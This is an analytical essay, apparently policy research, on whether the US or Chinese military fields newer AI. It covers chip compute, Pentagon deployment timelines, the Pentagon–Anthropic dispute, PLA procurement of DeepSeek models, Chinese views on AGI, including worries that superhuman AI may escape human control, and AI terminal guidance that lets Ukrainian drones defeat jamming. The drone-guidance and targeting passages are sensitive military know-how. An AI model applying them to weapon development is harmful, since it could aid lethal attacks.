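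AI's growing role in research might also extend the lead. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made overall progress 15 to 20% faster. If American labs moved 20% faster and Chinese labs got no such help, China's lag would grow by two months a year. The real effect would be smaller, because Chinese labs have good AI tools too. According to more recent OpenAI figures reported by Huxiu, the work that AI agents did each day for the average researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days between May and October 2026. But the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached only 1.68 times its 2025 level. One plausible reason is that agents can propose and program experiments faster than the available chips can run them. If so, better agents make additional chips more valuable.

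### The same chips run the models

Chips that can train a model can also run it, so a shortage affects military use as well as research. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at this work, though it expects that growth to slow. The raw computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year. A country that can't get the newest chips therefore falls further behind in running agents than its share of raw computing power suggests.

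In an all-out war, scaling01 notes, it would matter whether a country had a million of Nvidia's latest chips or only an older generation. If two militaries had equally good planning agents, the one with more computing power could run more of them at once, examine more options and get answers sooner. By the estimate quoted in the first section, America's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 is about seven times China's. If the United States used a seventh of its capacity to run models, China would need all of its own to match that, leaving none for research.

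The chip shortage may already be reducing the price advantage usually attributed to Chinese AI. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. By December, according to Huxiu, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored considerably higher. The two comparisons use different models and tests, and prices depend on more than chips. Still, a strategy of deploying "good enough" AI at scale requires AI that is cheap to run.

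Chinese companies can partly avoid the chip shortage by using data centers abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread. That helps Chinese companies win customers, but the Chinese military could hardly count on data centers in other countries during a war with the United States.

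The PLA may not need much compute, however. It has few planners, analysts and hackers compared with the number of consumers and office workers in China, and the small image-recognition models that guide drones run on chips inside the drones. The Chinese government could also order companies to give the armed forces priority. The PLA might then have enough capacity for its most important uses even during a severe shortage, but the labs would have fewer chips for experiments, and China's lag in research would grow.

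## How quickly the United States military puts new AI into use

The Pentagon can give its office staff a new chatbot model within weeks, but takes more than a decade on average to deliver a major new weapon. Most military uses of AI fall in between. The delay depends on how secret the data is, which other systems the model has to connect to, and how much a unit has to change the way it works.

### The order to deploy new models within 30 days

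The AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a six-page memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old." He orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release," and makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

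If the US military met that deadline everywhere, a research lead of six to nine months would give it newer AI than China's, even if China fielded each of its models on the day it came out.

Hegseth's measures also include a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has to justify the refusal within seven days. Seven "pace-setting projects," including one on AI agents for battle management, had six months to give their first demonstrations, and every service and command had to name at least three projects of its own to follow them. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't behave as intended.

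The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the hardest part will be making programs share their data and making security offices accept one another's approvals. If the Pentagon can't do this, the institute expects "pockets of excellence" instead of an advantage across the department.

The Pentagon has missed the 30-day deadline at least once. In April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. A Google executive gave that figure in Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). But if the official quoted in the first section is right, the department once integrated a version of Gemini in four days.

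Missing the deadline by four weeks does little harm in itself. Frontier models gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-week delay amounts to about one point. The number of military systems that get the new model at all matters much more.

### From contract to daily use

A company first needs a contract. Vincent (2025), of the news site DefenseScoop, reported that by December 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four developers of frontier models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying commercial AI can be fairly quick if an agency uses an existing government-wide contract, and slower if it has to negotiate a new one. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases, four of them at the Pentagon. It found that the Pentagon didn't systematically collect lessons from its purchases,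 so one office can repeat another's mistakes over data rights or testing requirements. The Pentagon agreed to change this.

The model then needs an "authorization to operate," an official's decision that a system is secure enough for a certain kind of data. This step can take much longer than 30 days. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. In June, ChatGPT was due in early July (Kelley and Konkel 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*), but it appeared on August 31, almost seven months after the announcement (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker 2026) mentions "months of security testing." xAI's Grok arrived the same day, although the Pentagon had planned to add it in early 2026 (Lexington Institute, *Google Gemini First Out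 of the Gate for GenAI in the Military*).

Those seven months are how long it took to admit a new supplier, and the version of ChatGPT that arrived in August may have been much newer than the one available in February. Once a supplier has been admitted, later versions can follow faster, as Gemini's did. Google says it also saves time by serving the government from its commercial cloud, using software to keep government and commercial use separate, whereas some competitors use separate data centers. Google is promoting its own product, but it is plausible that a company can get approval faster if it doesn't have to set up its model again in another data center.

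Each authorization covers only a certain level of secrecy. The three models on GenAI.mil are authorized for sensitive but unclassified data. In his memo, Hegseth called for models "at all classification levels," but more than eight months later James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, still described the move to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan, at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

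A model also needs data to be useful in operations. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogs listing the data they hold and how to access it. In May 2021, the Pentagon had already ordered them to keep such catalogs, so the repeated order suggests that many offices still hadn't fully complied almost five years later.

Testing also causes delays. A GAO report described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) found that problems with testing and evaluation were one reason new weapons reached troops late. Because general models keep changing, a commander who wants the newest version within 30 days has to accept a short test, rely on the supplier's own tests or have a system that tests each version automatically.

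Training and new routines come last and have no obvious end date. The Pentagon offers courses on each chatbot, and a special task force helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division build AI into their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). Hegseth gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to appoint someone to develop AI alongside ways of fighting. It is harder to set a deadline for a staff to learn when to trust a machine's plan.

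### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

When the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, about 80,000 people in the Defense Department were using generative AI. The department launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, and by Google's count it had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month.

The 1.7 million users mentioned in the first section seem to include everyone who has ever tried the platform. In September 2026, Mazol estimated that about half a million people, or one in six of the department's 3 million personnel, use generative AI "pretty much every day." The same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer reported more than two million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The two officials were probably counting differently, and Mazol's estimate of daily users comes closer to measuring fielding.

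Most of the known uses are in offices. The Pentagon's examples include a Navy recruiting official who built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and a laboratory director who drafted contract documents in hours instead of weeks. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the department's announcement of ChatGPT's arrival, which lists planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work matters because logistics can decide a war, but writing a memo about ammunition faster is different from using an AI agent to detect a shortage and reroute a shipment.

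That would require a connection to other software. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official with access to GenAI.mil complained that other programs can't call on the platform's models and that it can't work inside an email inbox. The official said that a private Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's impression, and the official's claim that it was impossible to build agents is hard to reconcile with the more than 100,000 that users had built on GenAI.mil by April. Perhaps the official meant agents that can act in other programs, which are more useful than ones that answer questions in a chat window.

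Frontier models have got closer to combat through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staffs choose targets. More than 100,000 people use Maven, according to a Pentagon official, but it has other functions, so that count doesn't show how many rely on its language models. Maven runs on classified networks and has included Claude and, more recently, ChatGPT and Grok. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) cites a source who said the military was using Anthropic's technology in its operations in Iran. So at least some American units were using a general model in a war by March 2026, while GenAI.mil was still limited to unclassified work. Maven already had users, data and security approval, so adding a language model to it was much easier than building a new system around one.

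Even if every connection existed, the military might not have enough compute. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference, "We don't have the capacity." He wants to reduce running costs by matching each job with a model of the right size. That is hard to reconcile with an order to deploy the newest models everywhere, and it supports the argument from those who prioritize deployment that a smaller or older model is often good enough.

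### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon lost access to one of its main suppliers' AI models for reasons unrelated to the models' quality.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Hegseth's January memo ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into all AI contracts within 180 days, which would rule out such restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26.

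The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred the Pentagon's contractors from any commercial activity with it, and allowed six months to move its work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

The formal decision, dated March 3, was narrower and stopped contractors from using Claude only in their work for the military. Microsoft's lawyers read it that way, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On March 6, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

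The ban was a serious disruption because the Pentagon had relied heavily on one company. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that until shortly before the ban, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later called this reliance a mistake regardless of one's view of the dispute, because any single supplier might fall behind the frontier.

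Anthropic sued and won part of its case. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside a designation the Pentagon had made under one procurement law. She found that the government hadn't adequately justified its decision, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The ruling didn't put Claude back into military systems. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a broader 2018 law, and Michael announced on September 3 that the company remained a supply-chain risk.

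On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the broader designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to fear that Anthropic might stop its software from doing what the military wanted. Michael had cited an incident in which, he said, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or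 risk a designation.

Part of the majority's reasoning concerns how quickly the military adopts new AI. Anthropic said that it had no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber." A military that insists on the newest model within 30 days therefore gives its suppliers regular opportunities to influence how its AI behaves. It can avoid this dependence by settling for an old open-weight model on its own computers. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had already warned that the 30-day rule could make the Pentagon more dependent on a few companies.

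Replacing Claude took about six months. On September 10, Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. The 180-day deadline had passed on September 2, so the remaining 10% was late. But Maven, probably the most important user, had switched "months ago." Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He isn't a neutral judge, since he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute. Bloomberg Government had also reported in March that Claude was a favorite among defense personnel.

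How much the loss of Claude matters depends on how far Anthropic is ahead of its American competitors. OpenAI also has a model near the top of Epoch's index, so the military probably loses little general ability for now. It would lose more if Anthropic pulled far ahead, or if Anthropic's models were much better at a particular military task. The ban also hasn't been complete, since the National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model. But the dispute shows that leading the world in AI research doesn't prevent a country's military from having to give up one of the country's best models.

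### New weapons and a new command

AI built into a weapon can't be used until the weapon is delivered. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's largest weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO expects the average to rise because several programs are overdue to set new delivery dates. A faster route for prototypes and early fielding is supposed to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and some finished without producing anything troops could use.

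These figures are an upper limit for military AI, not a typical value. A helicopter that takes 12 years to arrive can still get new software every year afterward if its designers made that possible. Hegseth's memo therefore requires AI systems to be modular, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. However, most weapons that would fight in a war in the next few years already exist, and many were designed when nobody planned for such updates.

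Money is another constraint. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS who describes the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition," estimates that AI receives only about 1% of the defense budget. Private companies pay to develop the general models, so the low figure doesn't prove neglect, but the Pentagon has to pay to connect those models to a 30-year-old radar or retrain a brigade staff.

The Pentagon is now trying hardest to reorganize its work on drones. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. One reason was an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to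 firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets January 7, 2027, as the deadline for choosing a commander. The command is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

A new command of this kind needs authorization from Congress, although the officials in charge write that Hegseth can delegate some existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Even on schedule, the Pentagon will need a year to set up the headquarters, and the drones, operators and tactics will take longer. A separate command might help overcome the resistance that Horowitz expects from fighter pilots, but it could also just become another party to the dispute.

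### The delay for each type of use

The table gives a plausible fielding delay for each type of use. The ranges for office work and new weapons are based on documented cases. The range for classified work relies more on judgment, and the range for connected agents is mostly an estimate.

| Type of use | Main evidence | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified office work, existing supplier | Versions of Gemini arrived after four days and after eight weeks | 1 week to 3 months |
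| Unclassified office work, new supplier | ChatGPT arrived almost seven months after the Pentagon announced it | 7 months or more |
| Classified analysis and planning | The Pentagon moved 90% of this work off Claude in six months, but GenAI.mil hadn't reached the secret network eight months after Hegseth's order | 3 to 12 months |
| Agents connected to operational data and command systems | In September 2026 the Pentagon was still working out how to integrate agents | 1 to 3 years |
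| AI that depends on a new weapon | The fast route should take 5 years, and major programs average more than 12 | 5 to 12 years or more |

Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new ability "in weeks, not years" is about right for the first row of the table but wrong for the last two, which fit Ding's skepticism much better. The earlier examples assumed 24 months for Country A, which is a reasonable guess for agents that take part in operations but far too long for a chatbot and too short for a new weapon.

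For office work with an existing supplier, the American delay is shorter than the American research lead of six to nine months, so the Chinese military can't have newer AI than the American military, however fast it fields its models. In classified work, China could be ahead only if the American delay were near the top of its range and China fielded its own models within a few months. For connected agents and new weapons, the American delay is so long that China could make up for its research lag by fielding them moderately faster. With a three-year Pentagon delay for such agents and a nine-month Chinese research lag, Chinese units would have the newer AI if the PLA fielded its agents in less than 27 months.

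## What China is deploying and whether it seeks the frontier

Outsiders can only estimate how long the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, takes to field a new AI model. The best public evidence is a collection of several thousand procurement notices in which Chinese units describe what they want to buy and how soon. The notices rarely show whether a system worked or whether troops now use it.

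### Intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernization as a progression from mechanization to informatization (networks and data) and then to "intelligentization," which adds AI. The PLA hopes to paralyze an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that coordinate its forces. It wants AI to find these weak points and speed up the decision to attack them.

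*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that China's big arms makers have struggled to develop the technology for military AI. The PLA therefore increasingly turns to commercial companies, under a policy of joining civilian and military industry called military-civil fusion. The PLA also has a particular reason to want AI that advises commanders, because it doesn't trust its officers to make good decisions. That distrust probably makes senior leaders keener to buy such systems, but an officer with poor judgment is also less likely to notice bad advice.

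### What PLA units have asked for

Probasco and her co-authors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to predict how certain kinds of events would develop. Many were for ways to detect American ships and submarines, which fits CSET's 2021 prediction that the PLA would use AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare.

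Most of the requests had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues conclude that many were probably for trials or prototypes, and they don't try to measure how much of this the PLA adopted. The total of 9,000 also overstates the number of AI systems, because it includes data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing. But it excludes classified purchases, which may be the most important.

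Records of signed contracts also suggest wide experimentation. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organizations, only 338 of which won more than one. The suppliers with the most contracts were mostly state-owned companies and institutes with long-standing ties to the PLA. But as a group, newer commercial suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Military-civil fusion has brought many new companies into defense work, though few of them have become major suppliers.

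### DeepSeek and other commercial models

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, an open-weight reasoning model. By March, a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a training system for hackers that would work with DeepSeek's models and include "intelligent attack." In August, another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick describe these requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, along with others for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles and for psychological warfare. The PLA has also sought models from Alibaba and iFlytek.

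The requests are a tiny share of PLA purchasing. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of notices naming DeepSeek in the six months to October 2025, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. But a unit can download an open-weight model without publishing a notice, so the true number of users could be much higher. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, perhaps because they respond to new products faster than state-owned ones.

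Some military institutions had begun pilots by then, but PLA experts disagreed about how useful the models were. Supporters favored DeepSeek because it runs on Huawei's less advanced chips and needs less computing power. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy objected that DeepSeek's R1 was too large for small drones. The more compact V3 would fit better, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes proposed overly aggressive target assignments. Defense research institutes also complained that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and that the tests used too few cases. Such problems can delay a system's use long after the supplier delivers it.

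Chinese military researchers have used American models too. For *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), published by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which described distilling stronger models into smaller ones. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which does military intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

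These are poor examples of the PLA using frontier American models. GPT-3.5 came out in 2022, three years before Unit 96941's paper, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown fellow who analyzed more than 60 of the papers, thinks the researchers want the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to reproduce than the answers. If so, they would gain more from newer models, provided they could get access.

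The papers are better evidence of a demand for small models that run on local hardware. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so that the drone could navigate and help choose targets after losing communications. The Academy of Military Sciences tested a target-recognition model on tactical hardware, but in simulated operations. Both models are narrow AI, which doesn't require a frontier model.

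### How old the PLA's AI is likely to be

The DeepSeek notices allow a rough estimate for military staff work. The Anhui unit published its request about two months after R1's release. If its supplier had the usual three to six months, the unit would have received its system five to eight months after the model appeared. Chinese models are now probably six to nine months behind American ones, so a similar purchase today would give:

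$$\text{age of AI in use} = (5\text{ to }8) + (6\text{ to }9) = 11\text{ to }17\ \text{months}$$

The PLA unit would therefore have the equivalent of an American model that was 11 to 17 months old. American units wait an estimated three to 12 months for models for classified analysis and planning (see the previous section), so they should usually have newer AI. The Chinese figure is also a low estimate, because it starts from an unusually quick request and counts a system as fielded once it is delivered.

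The PLA has a better chance with agents that work inside command systems or control drones. If the US military takes two years to field such an agent and Chinese research is nine months behind, the PLA would have to field its own in less than 15 months to have newer AI. A prototype delivered in six months would leave nine for testing, training and changes to the way units fight. The PLA might manage that for a drone swarm in a single brigade, but probably not across a whole theater command.

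The PLA may be slow to update its AI even when it makes the first purchase quickly. Most of the chip requests that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for hardware on a unit's own premises. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to work with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. If many units run their own servers, someone has to install and test each new model at each site, whereas the Pentagon can add one to GenAI.mil for everyone at once. The PLA may have central services that don't appear in public notices. If it doesn't, units could install fairly new models and still be running them two years later.

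### China's record of spreading technology

Ding expects AI to spread slowly in China. He reports in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud services matter because they let a company use a large model without buying its own servers. He blames China's slow adoption partly on internet censorship and rules about where companies may store data, and partly on large state-owned enterprises that were reluctant to entrust their data to outsiders. He also estimates that China has less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

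Much of this evidence is from before ChatGPT, and some of it is out of date. Ding listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt. By 2024 China had more than two million of them in its factories, over five times as many as the United States, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The size of Chinese manufacturing explains part of the difference, but it's hard to call China's use of robots a failure of diffusion. CSIS does agree with Ding about cloud computing, and describes Chinese adoption as still relatively low.

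Surveys of AI use disagree about which country is ahead:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Overall AI use | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The SAS survey also found American organizations slightly ahead in *fully* implementing AI. CSIS cites McKinsey as evidence that people in Greater China are more likely to use AI regularly at work, by 25% to 15%. But these figures seem to leave out people who use it both at work and at home, who make up another 31% and 42%. Including them gives 56% and 57%, exactly the totals in the table, so the two regions are about equal.

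The type of technology probably matters more than the national average. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in connected devices, and a group of advanced democracies, the "G7+", as dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital services. If militaries follow the same pattern, the PLA should do better at putting AI into drones than at building it into the software its headquarters use. China's military parade in September 2025 emphasized unmanned vehicles, which fits this pattern (The Decoder, *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*). A parade shows that the vehicles exist, but not how capable their AI is or whether ordinary units train with them.

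China's civilian AI strength helps the PLA only if the PLA can use it. By Ding's measure, China is well behind the United States in civil-military integration. The procurement records are somewhat more favorable to China, since hundreds of contracts went to commercial suppliers. But many requests were open only to companies at least three years old, which excludes the newest AI start-ups. An established company can still supply a start-up's model, and the PLA began asking for DeepSeek's models when DeepSeek was less than two years old.

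The evidence shows that PLA units try new commercial models quickly and in many roles, but not that China fields AI faster than the United States. Wide everyday use is better documented for the United States, where a Pentagon official counted half a million people as near-daily users, but this may be only because the Pentagon publishes more.

### The AI+ plan and artificial general intelligence

In August 2025 China's government issued its "AI+" plan for bringing AI into industry, public services and daily life, with adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for applications such as AI agents and intelligent devices. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told Congress in testimony published by Brookings that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and aren't aiming for AGI. An article in American Affairs suggests that China's emphasis on applications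 may be a sincere choice, and rejects the idea that China is just settling for less than the frontier.

The plan's targets concern the civilian economy, so they don't show how fast the PLA is adopting AI. A government can also pursue wide adoption and frontier research at the same time, and the Pentagon's strategy calls for both.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite, that AGI is a top priority of the Party. It cites local programs since 2020 and a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing. Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI." An official who uses it might be calling for a machine as intelligent as a person, or for ordinary software that can do several jobs.

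CNAS interprets China's behavior in four ways to judge whether the country is pursuing AGI. It finds some truth in all four and calls the result a "messy and still-developing mix." In its view, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Chinese AI companies are more open than their government about wanting to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI," and the chief executive of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has described AGI as the reason for founding the company. The PLA buys models from these companies, so it can benefit from their frontier research even if no general or minister has ordered it.

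### What two PLA scholars wrote about AGI

*Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) offers a rare view of how senior Chinese military thinkers regard AGI. It appeared in January 2025 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both belong to the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu spell out the Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI," so they fairly clearly mean human-level intelligence.

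Rong and Hu expect AGI to be far more disruptive than a mere upgrade to existing weapons, above all because it would speed up science and technology. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner make a similar argument for putting research first. Rong and Hu also worry that if AGI favors the attacker, striking first becomes the best defense and the risk of war rises. They end by asking how to learn to work with AGI and "how to guard against an adversary's AGI surprise strike."

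But much of the article is about the limits and dangers of AGI, and it offers no arms race plan, crash program or budget. Rong and Hu warn that AGI could make leaders overconfident. They also doubt that humans could control something more intelligent than themselves, and insist that people must keep overseeing it.

The article's English translator thinks Western analysts have paid it too little attention, but notes that it had no visible follow-up. PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 focused instead on practical matters such as deploying DeepSeek and connecting it to command systems. The newspaper's editors check articles for consistency with military and Party positions, so publication shows that these ideas were acceptable but doesn't show that they had become policy. The translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume none of China's top leaders think strategically about AGI.

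A secret military project remains possible. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a state-led Chinese push for AGI, acknowledged that he couldn't see into the defense sector. But a large secret project would need many advanced chips, which China is short of. It would also compete for engineers with the companies that make China's best models.

### Choice or shortage

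China emphasizes smaller, cheaper models partly because it is short of computing power. Lin Junyang, who led the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay for an answer once and use it many times (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

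Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that releasing open-weight models lets Chinese labs work close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Open releases also bring the labs users abroad, so they might release some models this way even if they had plenty of chips.

The Chinese government also wants small models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. A model that inspects car parts doesn't need to be able to prove theorems, and a model on board a drone has to run on a small computer. A country would want small models for work like this even if it had unlimited chips.

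Chip policy is a better test of Beijing's priorities because the two goals conflict there. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but McFaul and Bresnick report that Beijing issued guidance to limit its labs' use of foreign chips. A government that wanted to reach the frontier as soon as possible would presumably have let its labs buy as many as they could get, so Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for less dependence on the United States. It may still want to reach the frontier, since it would need a domestic chip industry to get there later against American opposition.

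Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If he is right, outsiders would find it harder to judge how far behind China is. The PLA would lose little, because the government could secure access for it, but smaller Chinese labs could no longer build on the best domestic models.

China's present emphasis on deployment gives American planners little assurance that it won't pursue frontier AI later. They would probably find it hard to tell whether China doesn't want to reach the frontier or still lacks the computing power to do so. If it lacks the computing power, better Chinese chips could change that within a few years.

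## What recent wars show about older and newer AI

The wars in Ukraine and Iran give some evidence of how useful older and newer AI are in combat. Ukraine has put small image-recognition models into cheap drones, while the United States attacked Iran with the help of the Maven targeting system, which includes language models from frontier companies. It is hard to tell how much AI mattered in either war, because air power, intelligence and stocks of munitions also affected the results.

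### Drones that recognize their targets

A typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers through goggles showing live video from its camera. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so an enemy can jam the drone by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its pilot. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video in the last seconds of flight, when small corrections matter most.

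Image recognition makes the radio link unnecessary at that stage. The pilot selects a vehicle on the screen while the signal is still good. A model on the drone's chip then tracks the vehicle from one video frame to the next, and the drone steers toward it even if the radio link is jammed. In early 2025 Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that such systems were taking over for the last 100 to 300 meters, and in some cases for two kilometers, beyond the reach of any plausible local jammer.

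Joshi also relayed hit rates. The last column of the table is one divided by the hit rate.

| Who or what guides the drone at the end | Hit rate | Drones needed per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15 to 20% | 5 to 7 |
| Pilot in an elite unit | up to 70 to 75% | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| AI | above 80% | 1.25 or fewer |

Joshi got the figures for pilots from Ukrainian drone operators. He got the figure for AI from the companies and other organizations that build the guidance systems, and they have an interest in a high number. It isn't clear whether the AI figure includes drones that crashed or were out of contact before the guidance took over. The three groups may also have attacked different kinds of targets.

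If the figures are roughly right, AI barely improves on an elite pilot, but it is valuable because it lets someone with about 30 minutes of training do as well as one. Raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% produces as many extra hits as quadrupling the number of drones. After that, a larger supply of drones helps much more with this job than a newer model does. Doubling the number of drones would double the hits, whereas even a perfect model would produce only a quarter more hits than one that succeeds 80% of the time.

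### How much of Ukraine's success is due to AI

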